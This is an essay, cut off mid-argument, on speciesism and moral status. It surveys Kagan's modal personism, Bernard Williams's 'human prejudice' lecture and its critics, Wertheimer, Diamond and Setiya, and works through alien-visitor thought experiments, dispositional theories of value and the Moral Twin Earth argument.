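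Other philosophers, such as Tom Regan, lower the requirement so that every conscious human qualifies, along with many animals. They can still say that killing a typical adult human is worse than killing a bird, because the human loses more. That reasoning doesn't cover a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of moral status, in which a baby with a fatal disease will die before she can think about the future. She has much the same interests at stake as a dog, so anyone who believes she has a stronger claim than the dog needs another explanation.

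An appeal to potential would cover healthy babies, who will be able to reason later. Joel Feinberg objected that potentially qualifying for a right does not give someone that right now, just as a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. That seems correct, though we owe children, unlike dogs, an education because of what they can become. An appeal to potential also doesn't cover the dying baby, or people whose disabilities permanently prevent them from reasoning.

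### What a being could have been

Shelly Kagan (2015), in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, writes that he long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling but came to doubt it. He argues that most of us aren't speciesists. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, which reports a lecture of his, gives his example of Superman. Nobody thinks Superman matters less, though he belongs to another species. Kagan argues that we actually believe persons matter more than non-persons. By "person" he means a being that is self-conscious and at least minimally rational, so unlike Tooley he uses the word to describe a being's psychology.

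Kagan's proposal for humans who aren't persons is modal personism, where "modal" refers to what is possible. Jeff McMahan explains the view and then criticizes it in *On ‘Modal Personism’*.

1. The interests of persons count for more than the equivalent interests of non-persons.
2. A human adult with a severe cognitive disability could have been a person, if her early development had gone normally.
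3. A dog could not have been a person, because of its genetic nature.
4. That a being could have been a person is itself a source of moral status.
5. So her interests count for more than those of a dog with the same mental abilities.

This passes the substitution test. A visitor whose mind failed to develop because of an injury in the egg would have the same status as the human adult, and humans and visitors could both accept that.

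Kagan's view also seems better than the simpler idea that a being gets its status from the normal members of its species. McMahan had imagined scientists giving some chimpanzees much more sophisticated minds. If these superchimps came to outnumber the others, the species norm would change, and every ordinary chimp would rise in status although nothing had happened to it. Kagan can avoid this result if he considers only what each chimp could have been. In his reply, *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer nevertheless treats the two views as much the same, and complains that defenders of natural law ethics had long held such a view and that critics had already written a great deal about it.

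McMahan doubts that many disabled people could have been persons in the required sense. He thinks that each of us is essentially a conscious mind, not a human organism. An anencephalic infant, born without the higher brain, never has the capacity for consciousness, so on his view no later person could have been that infant. He says the same of most people with severe cognitive disabilities, because the damage usually occurs before consciousness begins. He admits that his argument depends on a disputed theory of personal identity.

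McMahan's other objections don't. Kagan's official definition covers only beings that could have been persons and can no longer become persons. If we set aside McMahan's theory of identity, it therefore covers anencephalic infants but not healthy ones. McMahan finds it impossible to believe that anencephalic infants have the higher status. Kagan considers widening the definition to include potential persons. But a foetus late in pregnancy is closer to becoming a person than a severely disabled adult is, so its interests might then count for more than the adult's.

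Widening the definition of a potential person could also include dogs. Suppose that inserting some genes would make new tissue grow in a dog's brain, so that over several years the dog became a person. Then this dog is a potential person too. We might distinguish it from a baby because it needs outside help to develop, but McMahan regards this as a difference of degree, and babies do need years of feeding and conversation.

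It also isn't clear why it should matter so much what a being could have been. Someone who narrowly lost an election could have been president, but that doesn't give her a president's authority. Perhaps Kagan is relying on our sense that a severe cognitive disability is a misfortune for a human, while having the same abilities is no misfortune for a dog. A misfortune can be a reason to help someone, but it doesn't obviously make her headache count for more than a dog's equally bad headache.

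### Whether favouring conscious beings is a prejudice too

Singer counts only the interests of beings that can feel. Kagan thinks Singer can defend drawing the line there only by appealing to intuition. Other people have the intuition that human pain counts more than equal animal pain. Kagan concludes that if Singer's view isn't a mere prejudice, speciesism isn't one either.

Kagan describes prejudice as holding a belief on evidence you wouldn't otherwise think good enough. Racists typically rely on claims about intelligence or character that fail their own standards of evidence. A speciesist who trusts moral intuitions on other subjects applies the same standard by trusting them about species, and so isn't prejudiced in Kagan's sense.

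Hopster objects that a racist could give up the false claims and say that a white man's pain matters more. By Kagan's standard this racist might not be prejudiced, which suggests the standard is too lenient. Hopster also thinks we can weigh the two intuitions against each other. Singer's principle fits the values of fairness and non-discrimination that most of us hold. Speciesist intuitions, by contrast, benefit the people who have them, so we would expect people to have them whether or not they were true. Psychologists have found that people who favour their own species also tend to be more racist, sexist and homophobic. François Jaquet argues that belief in speciesism comes from the discomfort meat-eaters feel about eating animals, though Hopster says we don't yet know how much of the belief this explains.

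We could raise the same suspicion about consciousness, since everyone with the intuition that it matters has presumably been conscious. But people with that intuition have often had to give up eating meat because of it, whereas the intuition that humans matter more rarely leads humans to give up anything.

In *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* (2020), Samuel Director defends speciesists against the charge of prejudice. He lists more than twenty philosophers who hold speciesist views, and argues that at least some are as intelligent, well read and sincere as their opponents. He takes prejudiced people to be irrational, dismissive of the evidence and ill-intentioned, so opponents who agree with him about these philosophers can't also call them prejudiced. He may be right about the philosophers, but this gives little support to speciesism itself, because thoughtful and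 sincere people can hold an arbitrary principle.

Andrew Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, asks whether Singer's argument against speciesism would also refute the view that consciousness matters morally, which Lee calls sentientism. The argument against sentientism looks very similar to Singer's. (A different Lee imagined a community whose word "conscious" excludes lobsters.)

| Against speciesism | Against sentientism |
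|---|---|
| Equal interests matter equally. | Equal interests matter equally. |
| If speciesism is true, human interests matter more than the equal interests of non-humans. | If sentientism is true, the interests of conscious beings matter more than the equal interests of non-conscious ones. |
| So speciesism is false. | So sentientism is false. |

Lee replies that the argument on the right assumes that some non-conscious things have interests. Some non-humans clearly have interests, but no non-conscious things clearly do. By "clearly" he means that nearly everyone accepts the claim and philosophers widely support it. Hardly anyone denies that an octopus can be better or worse off, but people disagree about whether a plant or a corporation can. A sentientist can deny that plants have interests, so she doesn't have to say that their interests count for less. Lee therefore defines sentientism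 as the view that consciousness is what makes something capable of doing well or badly.

A speciesist could likewise say that only humans have interests, but would then have to deny that burning a dog makes the dog worse off. Lee found only one contemporary philosopher who had argued for such a view, R. G. Frey, who seems to have given it up later.

Lee considers the objection that he begs the question by relying on the claim that only conscious things have interests, which an opponent of sentientism would reject. He answers that he is only comparing how well supported the two arguments are, which requires the weaker claim that no non-conscious thing clearly has interests. Someone can accept this weaker claim without accepting sentientism.

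The answer is fair, but it limits what Lee can show, because what is clear in his sense depends on whom we ask. Suppose the argument from luck fails, and the visitors feel nothing, although they plan voyages, trade and write books about ethics. Their philosophers nearly all agree that visitors have interests, since anyone who wrecks a visitor's ship ruins the work of years. By their standards, some non-conscious beings clearly have interests, and Lee's asymmetry disappears. The first half of the asymmetry could also fail in a community that regarded animals as machines, as some followers of Descartes did.

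Lee can accept all this, because he doesn't claim to have shown that sentientism is true. But suppose someone thinks the unfeeling visitors' projects matter for the visitors' own sake. Telling her that only conscious beings have interests would beg the question unless we had an independent account of what makes a life go well. One account Lee suggests is that only experiences make anyone better or worse off. Another is that every good thing in a life, including friendship and knowledge, partly involves experience. She can examine these accounts without first agreeing that the visitors don't matter. She may also find that wrecking an unfeeling visitor's ship seems more like breaking a machine than hurting somebody.

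Both arguments in the table start from the claim that equal interests matter equally, which Lee takes for granted. Speciesists deny this claim, so asserting it to them without support would beg the question. But Singer supports it by comparing speciesism with racism, and cases like the visitors add some support. Kagan thinks the principle has exceptions, since many people believe that suffering matters less when the sufferer deserves it. That exception doesn't favour any species, so it does little to help a speciesist.

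Kagan's own view does not refer to any species, but it conflicts with Singer's principle of equal consideration, as speciesism does. If a person and a dog have equally bad headaches, Singer's principle gives both headaches the same weight, while Kagan gives the person's headache more.

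## Being human as a moral reason in its own right

Singer, Tooley and Kagan disagree about which properties make a being matter, but none of them thinks "she's human" is a complete answer to why somebody matters. Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture published after his death, argued that it often is. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking whether they can reason or think about their own futures.

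### More important to us

People often suspect that anyone who favours humans must believe that humans have special importance in the universe. Renaissance writers did believe this. Some celebrated human excellence, while Luther thought that humans were wretched sinners whose fall mattered enormously to God. Williams finds a less obvious version of the same belief in Bertrand Russell, who dwelt on how tiny and short-lived we are. To feel insignificant for that reason, you have to imagine a cosmic scale on which humans score very low. The philosopher Frank Ramsey said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends.

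The main argument runs as follows.

1. Nothing is important or unimportant from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view.
2. So people who give humans special consideration need not think that humans are more important absolutely. They may only mean that humans are more important to us.
3. In our moral thinking, "it's a human being" works as a reason without support from any further reason.
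4. Personists want to replace it with properties such as rationality and self-awareness. If they say that these matter because we value them, we can answer that we value being human too. If they say that it is simply better for the world to contain them, they are relying on absolute importance again.
5. So personists have no firmer foundation for their view than people who favour humans have for theirs.

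To see the point of the third step, suppose someone says that we may eat pigs but not people because people have languages, literature and technology. These have no obvious connection to being eaten, so she would have to add that it is simply better for literature to flourish than for whatever pigs do to flourish. Even if it were better for one kind of animal to flourish, it isn't clear why it should be ours. The spread and variety of insects is among the most spectacular results of evolution, but people spray fields without first working out whether humans are more wonderful than insects.

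Most of Williams's opponents could accept the first two steps. Singer, for example, doesn't think the universe cares about anything either. The steps show that people can favour humans without being mistaken about the universe, but those people could still be mistaken in some other way. A judge's son matters more to her than other defendants do, and she would still be wrong to acquit him for that reason.

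### Whether racists could say the same

Williams thinks that favouring humans differs in structure from racism and sexism. Racists have seldom offered "because he's white" as a reason by itself. They usually discriminated without giving a reason, and when somebody demanded one, they made false claims about intelligence or character that helped keep the system going. We favour humans openly, for example when we talk about human rights, and we don't support the practice with such excuses. Williams admits that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference. A critic could say that the prejudice goes so deep that we can't even think of excuses for it.

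Julian Savulescu attacked this step in "The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings" (2009). He argued that racists could use race exactly as we use "human", as a reason that needs no support, and that people who favour humans could also offer bad excuses, such as that only humans have souls. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replied that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, not how they have to work, and that a fact about us can be deep even if it could have been otherwise.

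Grau seems to be right about what Williams meant, but Savulescu's imagined racist still needs an answer. Suppose the racist makes no false claims about anyone and says only that white people are more important to white people. Anyone who accepts "more important to us" as a good enough reason when humans give it needs to explain why it isn't good enough when the racist gives it.

Williams's best reply relies on a different contrast, between those who can answer back and those who can't. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how white people should treat them is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves and demand a justification from him. But how we should treat the other animals on Earth is the only question there could be about them, since none of them can ask for a justification or understand one.

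This explains what is wrong with the racist, but it relies on the ability to ask for reasons, which the visitors have and human babies don't. Williams accepts the point about the visitors. He says that anyone who thought their arrival raised only the question of how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. So his contrast between racism and the human prejudice is strong when we compare ourselves with pigs, but it mostly disappears when we compare ourselves with the visitors.

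### Whether pain is bad without a cosmic scale

Savulescu's other main objection is to the fourth step. He says personists need not believe in any "supernatural entity or cosmic order", because they can appeal to the badness of suffering. If somebody is in pain, your reason to relieve it comes from how bad the pain is, not from your disapproval of it.

This gives the personist an option that the fourth step leaves out. When a hermit burns his hand, the pain is bad for him. It doesn't have to be bad for the universe, and it would be no less bad for him if nobody valued him. A personist can say that a visitor's pain is bad for the visitor in the same way, and that this gives anyone who could help a reason to do so.

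Williams would have rejected the last part. He held that you have a reason to do something only if you could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motivations you already have, a view called internalism about reasons. It implies that if nothing in a cruel man's motivations could lead him to care about the visitor, the visitor's pain gives him no reason to help, though the rest of us can still call him cruel. Savulescu finds this unacceptable because it would mean that parents who didn't care about their children had no reason to care about them.

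Grau replies that this makes Williams sound much cruder than he was. Williams counted loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects among a person's motivations, and he gave imagination a large role in deliberation. A cold father who imagined his daughter waiting for him at the window might come to care about her, and if sound deliberation could lead him to care, he already has a reason to. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) defends Williams's account of reasons along similar lines and in more detail.

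Grau adds that Savulescu could win this dispute without refuting Williams. If some reasons don't depend on our motivations, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humans as such. That's possible, but it needs an argument. A personist can ask you to think about what a burn feels like, but it is much harder to say what you should think about to see that being human matters in itself.

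Savulescu treats the idea of a reason independent of anyone's motivations as basic, and Grau complains that he simply asserts it. The example of pain fits Savulescu's and Williams's views equally well. Savulescu could point out that your own pain seems bad before you have considered whether anybody minds it, but wanting it to stop is already one of your motivations. Arguing that pain can't be bad in itself because only a cosmic standard could make it bad would beg the question against Savulescu. Williams separately argued that a reason must be something that could explain why a person acts. Savulescu can examine that argument without first agreeing about humans, so this premise of Williams's is disputed rather than question-begging.

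### An observer who feels everything

Utilitarians sometimes explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer. Roderick Firth described this figure in 1952 as "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". In the simple version Williams discusses, the observer takes on all the suffering in the world, weighs it all equally, and wants as little of it as possible. By comparison, we look biased, because we care most about those close to us in place, family, nation or species.

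Williams first asks what the observer would want us to do about nature. Animals inflict much of the suffering it sees on one another, so perhaps we should stop lions from killing zebras. Utilitarians usually answer that this would be a poor use of our time. Williams finds such answers unconvincing, and suspects that they cover up a more basic sense that the idea is crazy. But not everyone shares that sense. Grau quotes a 2010 newspaper article in which McMahan was inclined to accept that we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species.

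The second objection is more fundamental.

1. The observer is supposed to correct our sympathies by taking on everyone's suffering as vividly as we feel our own.
2. Anyone like us who did this, even for a few seconds, would find it unbearable and would want to annihilate the planet.
3. We ought not to annihilate the planet.
4. So we should not guide our actions by what the observer takes on.

Singer and Savulescu both reply that the second step works only if suffering is all that counts. In his "Reply to Bernard Williams" (2009), Singer says he has always counted pleasures and satisfactions too. He thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who took on these as well as the suffering to destroy everything. Grau answers that Williams knew this and chose the simplest version because he thought his point applied to all of them. He points to a scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in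 which Alyosha tells Ivan that he wouldn't create a world where people were happy in the end if it required torturing one small child to death. An observer who really felt that child's pain might likewise think that no amount of happiness elsewhere made up for it.

Perhaps it would, but people in terrible pain aren't always the best judges of whether life is worth continuing. A patient may beg to die and be glad a month later that nobody listened. A utilitarian can therefore imagine an observer who weighs suffering impartially without vividly feeling it, much as a doctor in an emergency ward can tell which patient is worse off without feeling what either of them feels. Williams would ask why we should listen to such an observer, since the model was supposed to persuade us by extending a sympathy we already have. That is a good question for people who rely on the model, but Singer's comparison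 of speciesism with racism doesn't rely on it.

Williams also wrote that we cannot care equally about all the suffering in the world, and that this is "a condition of our existence and our sanity". Savulescu's counterexample is Peter Singer, who tries to care about all of it and still exists. Grau answers that accepting a duty to care equally is different from caring equally. He is right, but Singer's principle requires only that we give like interests the same weight when we decide what to do, which a sane person could at least attempt.

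### Aliens who think we should go

At the end of his lecture, Williams imagines arrivals rather like our visitors. If they attack us, he thinks the ethical question is easy, because we may defend ourselves. Other cases are harder. One group of aliens is kind and wants to live very closely with us, but their faces seem to be seething with worms. Another group is reasonable, benevolent and not bad-looking, and has long experience of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to trouble, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities.

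Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters might use the slogan "Defend humanity", and everyone would recognize this as an ethical appeal, just as people recognize appeals to Basque separatism as ethical whether or not they support the cause. Williams concludes that we already have the ethical concept the resisters would be using, loyalty to one's species. We don't usually need to spell it out because no other animal on Earth can think about its own species in the same way.

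The collaborators, by contrast, would rely on principles they shared with the aliens. Williams then supposes that the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history well, conclude that things will never get better in this part of the universe until we are removed. Collaborators might disagree, but he doesn't see how they could be sure that their reluctance wasn't, by their own standards, one more self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

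Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right. He thinks it fanciful that a fair and far-sighted judge would ever find it necessary to remove us, but says we should accept our removal if it were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu says that people may resist out of self-interest even when morality requires them to give up their lives. He also thinks we might have reason to save or create vastly superior beings instead of continuing the human line. Grau prefers Singer's candour and objects that bringing in self-interest changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally justified.

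A personist who isn't a utilitarian has a better answer than either of these. On Kant's view, killing people to improve the universe is wrong because it treats them merely as means, and it would be just as wrong for humans to kill the visitors for that purpose. A Kantian could join the resisters without any loyalty to her species, and Kantian aliens could join her. So this case is mainly a problem for people who think a large enough benefit can justify killing anyone.

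Loyalty to our species explains more in cases where nobody is killed. Suppose the aliens persuade us to have fewer and fewer children over several generations and leave the Earth to beings who behave better than we do. Perhaps nobody would have violated anyone's rights, but many of us would still feel that we had let go of something we ought to have kept. Since the new inhabitants would also be persons, concern for persons in general would not explain that feeling, but attachment to our own species would.

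### How much loyalty could justify

In *Bernard Williams*, a reminiscence of his years as Williams's doctoral student at Cambridge, McMahan calls the lecture "a profound disappointment" and makes two objections to it. The first is that special relationships strengthen our reasons to help people much more than our reasons not to harm them. You have a far stronger reason to pull your own child out of a river than a stranger's, but your reason not to kill a stranger's child is almost as strong as your reason not to kill your own. So even if sharing a species is an important relationship, it could explain why we might rescue a severely disabled human before an animal with similar abilities, but it couldn't make it acceptable to torment or kill the animal.

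McMahan's second objection is that some relationships matter more than others. Being someone's parent matters a great deal, while being someone's fellow citizen doesn't give you a much stronger reason to help her than to help a foreigner. He puts sharing a species among the weakest relationships, along with sharing a race. McMahan (2005) argues in *Our Fellow Creatures* that severely disabled humans can't share our values any more than animals can, so what we have in common with those humans is purely biological.

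He also considers what Martians would owe to such people. If a severely disabled woman has a special claim because of her relation to other humans, Martians, who lack that relation, don't have the same reason to respect her claim. They might treat her well for our sake, much as we take care not to hurt other people's pets. Most people who say that every human being matters would find that far too weak.

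Grau answers the point about biology by saying Williams meant the ordinary idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics and isn't morally neutral. Savulescu had argued that we probably wouldn't be very bothered if we discovered that half the human population is based on silicon, and concluded that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that the case shows only that the scientific notion of species doesn't matter, because we would still count our silicon neighbours as human.

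This reply makes it less clear who is human. If our silicon neighbours count as human because they have always lived among us, a visitor who has spent forty years here might count too. But a baby with a severe disability counts from birth, before she has shared anyone's life. So the ordinary idea of being human seems to include both sharing a life with humans and having human parents, and we would have to say which matters when a being has only one.

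Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, thinks that Singer and McMahan have misunderstood Williams's lecture. McMahan took it to contain Williams's best defence of eating meat. The lecture doesn't offer one, and Williams says in it that opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies towards animals. Still, anyone who uses loyalty to our species to defend factory farming has to answer McMahan's point about helping and harming.

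Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, vary the burning building case. They think we would feel much less need to mobilize every resource if we heard that the people inside were permanently unconscious. They also hold that if we could save only one of a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person, we would have to save the alien. But if the human were also a person, it at least seems plausible that we could choose the human. They suggest that this slight preference might rest on humans' shared history, in which we developed the abilities that make us persons. It would apply only after we had met our stronger duties to all persons, human or not.

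Their first change removes more than personhood, since permanently unconscious people can't be frightened or hurt. A better test would be a ward of patients with advanced dementia, who may not be persons by Tooley's definition but can be afraid. Most people would want the fire brigade to hurry there just as fast, and faster than to a kennel of dogs. Singer could reply that this shows what most people think without showing that they ought to think it.

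Savulescu claims that even in practice we mainly value persons, pointing out that we sometimes remove the feeding tubes of patients with severe brain damage or advanced dementia. Grau doubts that removing a tube shows that we don't value the patient's life, and adds that many of our other practices show that we value humans as such. Jaquet notes in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (2025) that most people treat animals in ways they would never dare treat other humans.

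### Reasoning as a member of a species

In *Slandering Speciesism*, Wertheimer (2005) accepts the name "speciesist" but defines it narrowly, as someone who thinks that being human is enough to have our moral status. This doesn't imply that being human is necessary, or that animals don't matter. He points out that people have always been able to imagine members of other species as their equals, such as the crowd in the *Star Wars* cantina, and that a speciesist can be a vegan.

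His case for speciesism has three main steps.

1. To act on reasons, I have to be able to generalize them. For example, I accept that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us.
2. A rule like this is incomplete until we say who "we" and "others" are, so I need some category to which I take myself to belong.
3. The category that says most about what I am is my biological species, because it shapes how I perceive, think, feel and live with others.

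So each of us has reason to include every human being in these rules. Wertheimer doesn't present this as a strict proof, because he thinks nothing more basic could prove such a principle. He adds that nearly everyone has always believed it, which he counts as evidence for it.

On this account, we are bound to other humans because they are what we are, not because they have some impressive property. Wertheimer calls this an indexical feature, meaning that it depends on who is speaking, as "here" depends on where the speaker is. He answers the comparison with racism by saying that the racial counterpart of his view is that belonging to my race is enough to make someone my equal. That is harmless, and it follows from the claim that being human is enough. Racism becomes vicious when someone adds that people of other races count for little.

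The answer is good, but if speciesism is harmless because it implies nothing about other species, then it can't justify giving humans priority over them without another premise.

A Kantian would dispute the third step. She can agree that my species explains more about me than any other category, and still say that when I ask what I have reason to do, the category that matters is beings who can ask such questions. Wertheimer has independent support for his step. He points out, for instance, that our concept of red is roughly that of looking red to a normal human, and that we would have no idea how to define a normal person of no particular species. This is evidence that our concepts start from our species, but not that our moral rules have to be limited to it.

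Wertheimer says that we also need a species-neutral idea of a person, for beings that can make agreements and take responsibility. If the visitors can do this, they have claims on us, partly because they can assert those claims themselves. And if they care about their infants and disabled as we care about ours, we must extend equality to their infants and disabled too. So a human baby has her status because she is one of us, while a visitor's baby gets it from us through the adults who can speak for it. The visitors would think that their own babies have this status as members of their kind, and that ours get it from them through human adults.

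### The idea of a fellow human

Cora Diamond argues that personists have misunderstood how moral thought gets started. In "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978), she observes that we don't eat our dead, even when they have died in accidents and their flesh is good to eat. Singer's principle can't easily explain this, since a corpse has no interests. She thinks that not being something to eat is part of our idea of a human being, rather than a conclusion we draw from noticing what humans are capable of. She says we learn that idea partly by "sitting at a table where WE eat THEM", and by giving people names and holding funerals for them. In *Minding What Already Matters* (2010), Crary draws on Wittgenstein to make a related argument that theories which look only at each individual's characteristics fail to do justice to our relations with humans and with animals.

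Diamond, a vegetarian, thought we can come to see an animal as a fellow creature in something like the way we see a person as a fellow human. She considered this a better reason not to eat it than a calculation of its interests.

An obvious worry is that people have often been too narrow in whom they see as fellow humans. Wertheimer mentions anthropologists' reports that many isolated tribes call themselves by a name that translates as "human". Diamond could answer that people have corrected this fault by applying the idea of a fellow human more fully. In 1787, Josiah Wedgwood's pottery produced a medallion for the campaign against the slave trade that showed a man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The campaigners appealed to the man's humanity without asking the public to test his reasoning.

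Their appeal worked, to the extent that it did, because the man really was human, so it wouldn't help a visitor. The visitor might hope that we would come to see it as a fellow creature, but if some of us didn't, the rest of us would need to say what they were missing. The natural answer is its pain or its plans, which are the kinds of thing personists talk about. McMahan, replying to Diamond more directly, agrees that personists can't easily justify our treatment of the dead, but asks whether that counts against the theory or against the practice.

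Kieran Setiya's "Humanism" (2018) bases the moral importance of being human on an Aristotelian view of practical reason. On such views, we judge a living thing by the standards of its kind. An oak with shallow roots is a poor oak, and Philippa Foot, who did much to revive the approach, held that a wolf that eats with the pack but won't hunt with it is defective as a wolf. Reasoning about what to do is part of how humans live, so there are human standards for doing it well. If humans who reason well give weight to other humans simply as humans, then "she's human" is a good reason for us, and we don't need to justify it by her intelligence or her capacity for pain.

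This would explain why the reason can be basic without being arbitrary, but we still have to find out what good human reasoning is like. If we look at what humans usually do, favouring one's own tribe may be as natural as favouring one's own species. If we ask instead what wise humans would do, Singer will say that they give a dog's pain the same weight as an equal human pain, and assuming otherwise begs the question against him.

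Another problem is that if alien visitors' standards of reasoning came from their own form of life, they might reason perfectly well and see nothing wrong with dissecting us. To rule this out, Kant wanted a moral law that would bind every rational being. An Aristotelian can hope that any species that talks and cooperates would have standards much like ours, but she could not know this without studying such species.

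### When the visitors say "one of us"

The visitors could give most of these arguments in their own words. What follows depends on which claim they copy.

| A human says | A visitor says | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are more important to us. | Visitors are more important to us. | Yes |
| I may save a human first. | I may save a visitor first. | Yes |
| Being human is enough for full moral status. | Being a visitor is enough for full moral status. | Yes |
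| Humans have a higher moral status than visitors. | Visitors have a higher moral status than humans. | No |

The first two rows are about loyalty, and the swap creates no problem for them, just as it created none for parents who each save their own child. Humans and visitors could even accept the same principle, that every being may show some extra concern for its own species. That principle is species-neutral by the definition we began with, because it names no species and favors humans only when a human applies it.

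Moral status is different because it gives reasons to everyone, including the visitors, and "she's one of us" can't be their reason to respect a human. So even in the third row, where the two claims are compatible, loyalty can't make both of them true. Wertheimer uses his idea of a person to supply the missing reason. Without something like it, the visitors' respect for us would depend on whether they happened to like us.

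The objection to human-centred ethics that we set out at the start was aimed at someone who concludes that the alien visitors don't matter for their own sake. Williams treats "it's a human being" as one reason among others, and expects the arrival of intelligent aliens to raise serious ethical questions. He never concludes that the visitors don't matter for their own sake, so he doesn't beg the question about them.

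Williams rejects Singer's assumption that we can step back from our loyalties and ask whether they are justified by a standard independent of human life. He thinks that no such standard exists, and that personists who ask for one don't have one either. It would be unfair to call this begging the question, because he supports it with independent arguments about cosmic importance and about what it takes to have a reason. If those arguments succeed, personists and people who favour humans start from the same position, though that doesn't show that favouring humans is right. Grau suspects that the two sides differ in how much authority they give to moral theory, and that no argument will fully settle the matter.

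But Singer doesn't need a standard from outside human life. Williams says that we can reflect on our reactions and change them to some extent, and that we have reasons to extend our sympathies to animals. Most of us already think that a burn is bad for a dog, and we object when people ignore someone's pain because of the group she belongs to. Someone who notices that she believes both may begin to wonder whether she is right to care so much less about the dog. Telling her that the dog isn't human only repeats the preference she has begun to doubt.

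## Whether moral words refer to what humans value

When a human and a visitor argue about ethics, the human word "right" and the visitor's word for it may not mean the same thing, though it is natural to assume they do. Some philosophers think that moral words refer to whatever we would value on reflection. If "we" means humans, then human attitudes help determine even Singer's standard, and a visitor using its own species' word may be talking about something else.

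### What we would value

*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) discusses this kind of view in three linked papers. Smith begins with a puzzle about moral judgement and motivation. The judgement that it is right to help someone seems to be a belief, since it can be true or false. It also seems to motivate, so there is something irrational about making it and having no desire to help. But if only desires can motivate us, as Hume thought, it's hard to see how a belief could have a built-in connection with one. Dispositional theorists answer that the belief is about what we would want in suitable conditions. Someone who believes she would want to help if she were thinking clearly, but doesn't want to, is being inconsistent.

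Lewis stated a theory of this kind for values in general. He held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it in ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it, so an addict who wishes he didn't crave a drug desires it without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as we can.

Lewis also asked who "we" are. If the word covers only the speaker, two people who argue about whether loyalty is a value are each describing themselves. If it covers every being that could possibly value anything, then nothing is a value if even one species has odd tastes. Lewis's answer was, roughly, that a speaker means herself and those like her, and usually hopes that this includes her audience. Here "we" will mean all humans, which optimistically assumes that humans would end up valuing the same things.

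Lewis pointed out that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. The definition then seems to imply that seasickness would have been good, but most of us would rather say that we would have valued something bad.

A theorist can allow for this by making the reference of "good" rigid. Suppose a family marks a doorframe at their daughter's height on her tenth birthday and calls it "Anna's mark". Her height fixed where the mark is. If they later wonder whether she would have reached the mark had she been ill that year, they keep the mark where it is and imagine a shorter girl. Likewise, on the rigid view, "good" picks out what actual humans would value, even when we talk about beings who value something else. "Water" works in much the same way. Lewis thought that rigid reference made the worry about seasickness harder to express without removing it.

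### The species that sorts pebbles

In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a species that cares above all about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Its members eat, mate and trade only so they can keep sorting. They all accept heaps of 23 and 29. A great leader once declared a heap of 91 correct, but later generations realized it wasn't and scattered every heap of that size, including his original one of gemstones. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, and the war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

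The pebble-sorters judge heaps by intuition, but a reader can work out that a heap is correct if it contains a prime number of pebbles. The leader was wrong because 91 is 7 × 13, and the philosopher's display was persuasive because 1,957 is 19 × 103. The pebble-sorters therefore have real disagreements, and some make mistakes, even though their standard comes from a peculiarity of their species.

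Suppose a pebble-sorter lands on Earth and wants to demolish a hospital, because the rubble would complete a heap of 101. Its language has a word that guides its decisions the way "right" guides ours. Yudkowsky writes such words with the prefix "p", as in "p-right".

| Claim | Human | Pebble-sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Demolishing the hospital is p-right. | True | True |
| Demolishing the hospital is right. | False | False |

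On the rigid view, the two of them agree about everything in the table and still fight over the hospital. They can conflict without either being mistaken about anything, just as two people can when they want the same parking space.

Philippa Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette, which Smith discusses, helps to explain how humans and pebble-sorters can agree and remain unmoved. Etiquette once required people to answer a third-person letter in the third person. You can know this rule and apply it correctly without caring about it. Similarly, a human who has learned what "p-right" means can apply the word correctly to heaps without caring whether they are p-right, and a pebble-sorter can do the same with "right" and hospitals.

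Yudkowsky (2012), in *By Which It May Be Judged*, doesn't accept "rigid designation" as a description of his view, because he thinks the words hardly matter. He wants to talk about a particular standard, whatever word people use for it. In his example, three people find a pie, and one of them, Zaire, insists that it is fair for him to have it all. Yudkowsky thinks a third each is fair. If Zaire uses "fair" to mean that he gets everything, he has changed the subject, and that gives nobody a reason to hand over the pie.

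Yudkowsky also denies being a relativist. He says we should follow the human standard because it is right, not because it is human, and that killing babies would still be wrong if someone rewired us all to approve of it. Both claims follow from rigid reference. A pebble-sorter can correctly make the matching claims about what is p-right.

### Martians who seem to disagree with us

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons think this sort of theory gets disagreement wrong. They call their argument Moral Twin Earth, after Putnam's story about water. They give a version with humans and Martians in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996).

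1. Suppose that all humans, if they reflected as well as possible, would accept a theory on which the right act is the one with the best consequences. All Martians would accept a theory of duties that forbids some acts whatever the consequences.
2. The Martians have a word that plays the same part in their lives as "right" does in ours. They use it when they decide what to do and when they criticize one another.
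3. If such a word refers to whatever fits its users' own ideal theory, the human word and the Martian word refer to different properties.
4. In that case, a human who says it is right to kill one person to save five does not contradict a Martian who says it isn't.
5. But they do contradict each other. If the two peoples met, they would translate each other's moral words and argue.
6. So moral words don't get their reference in this way.

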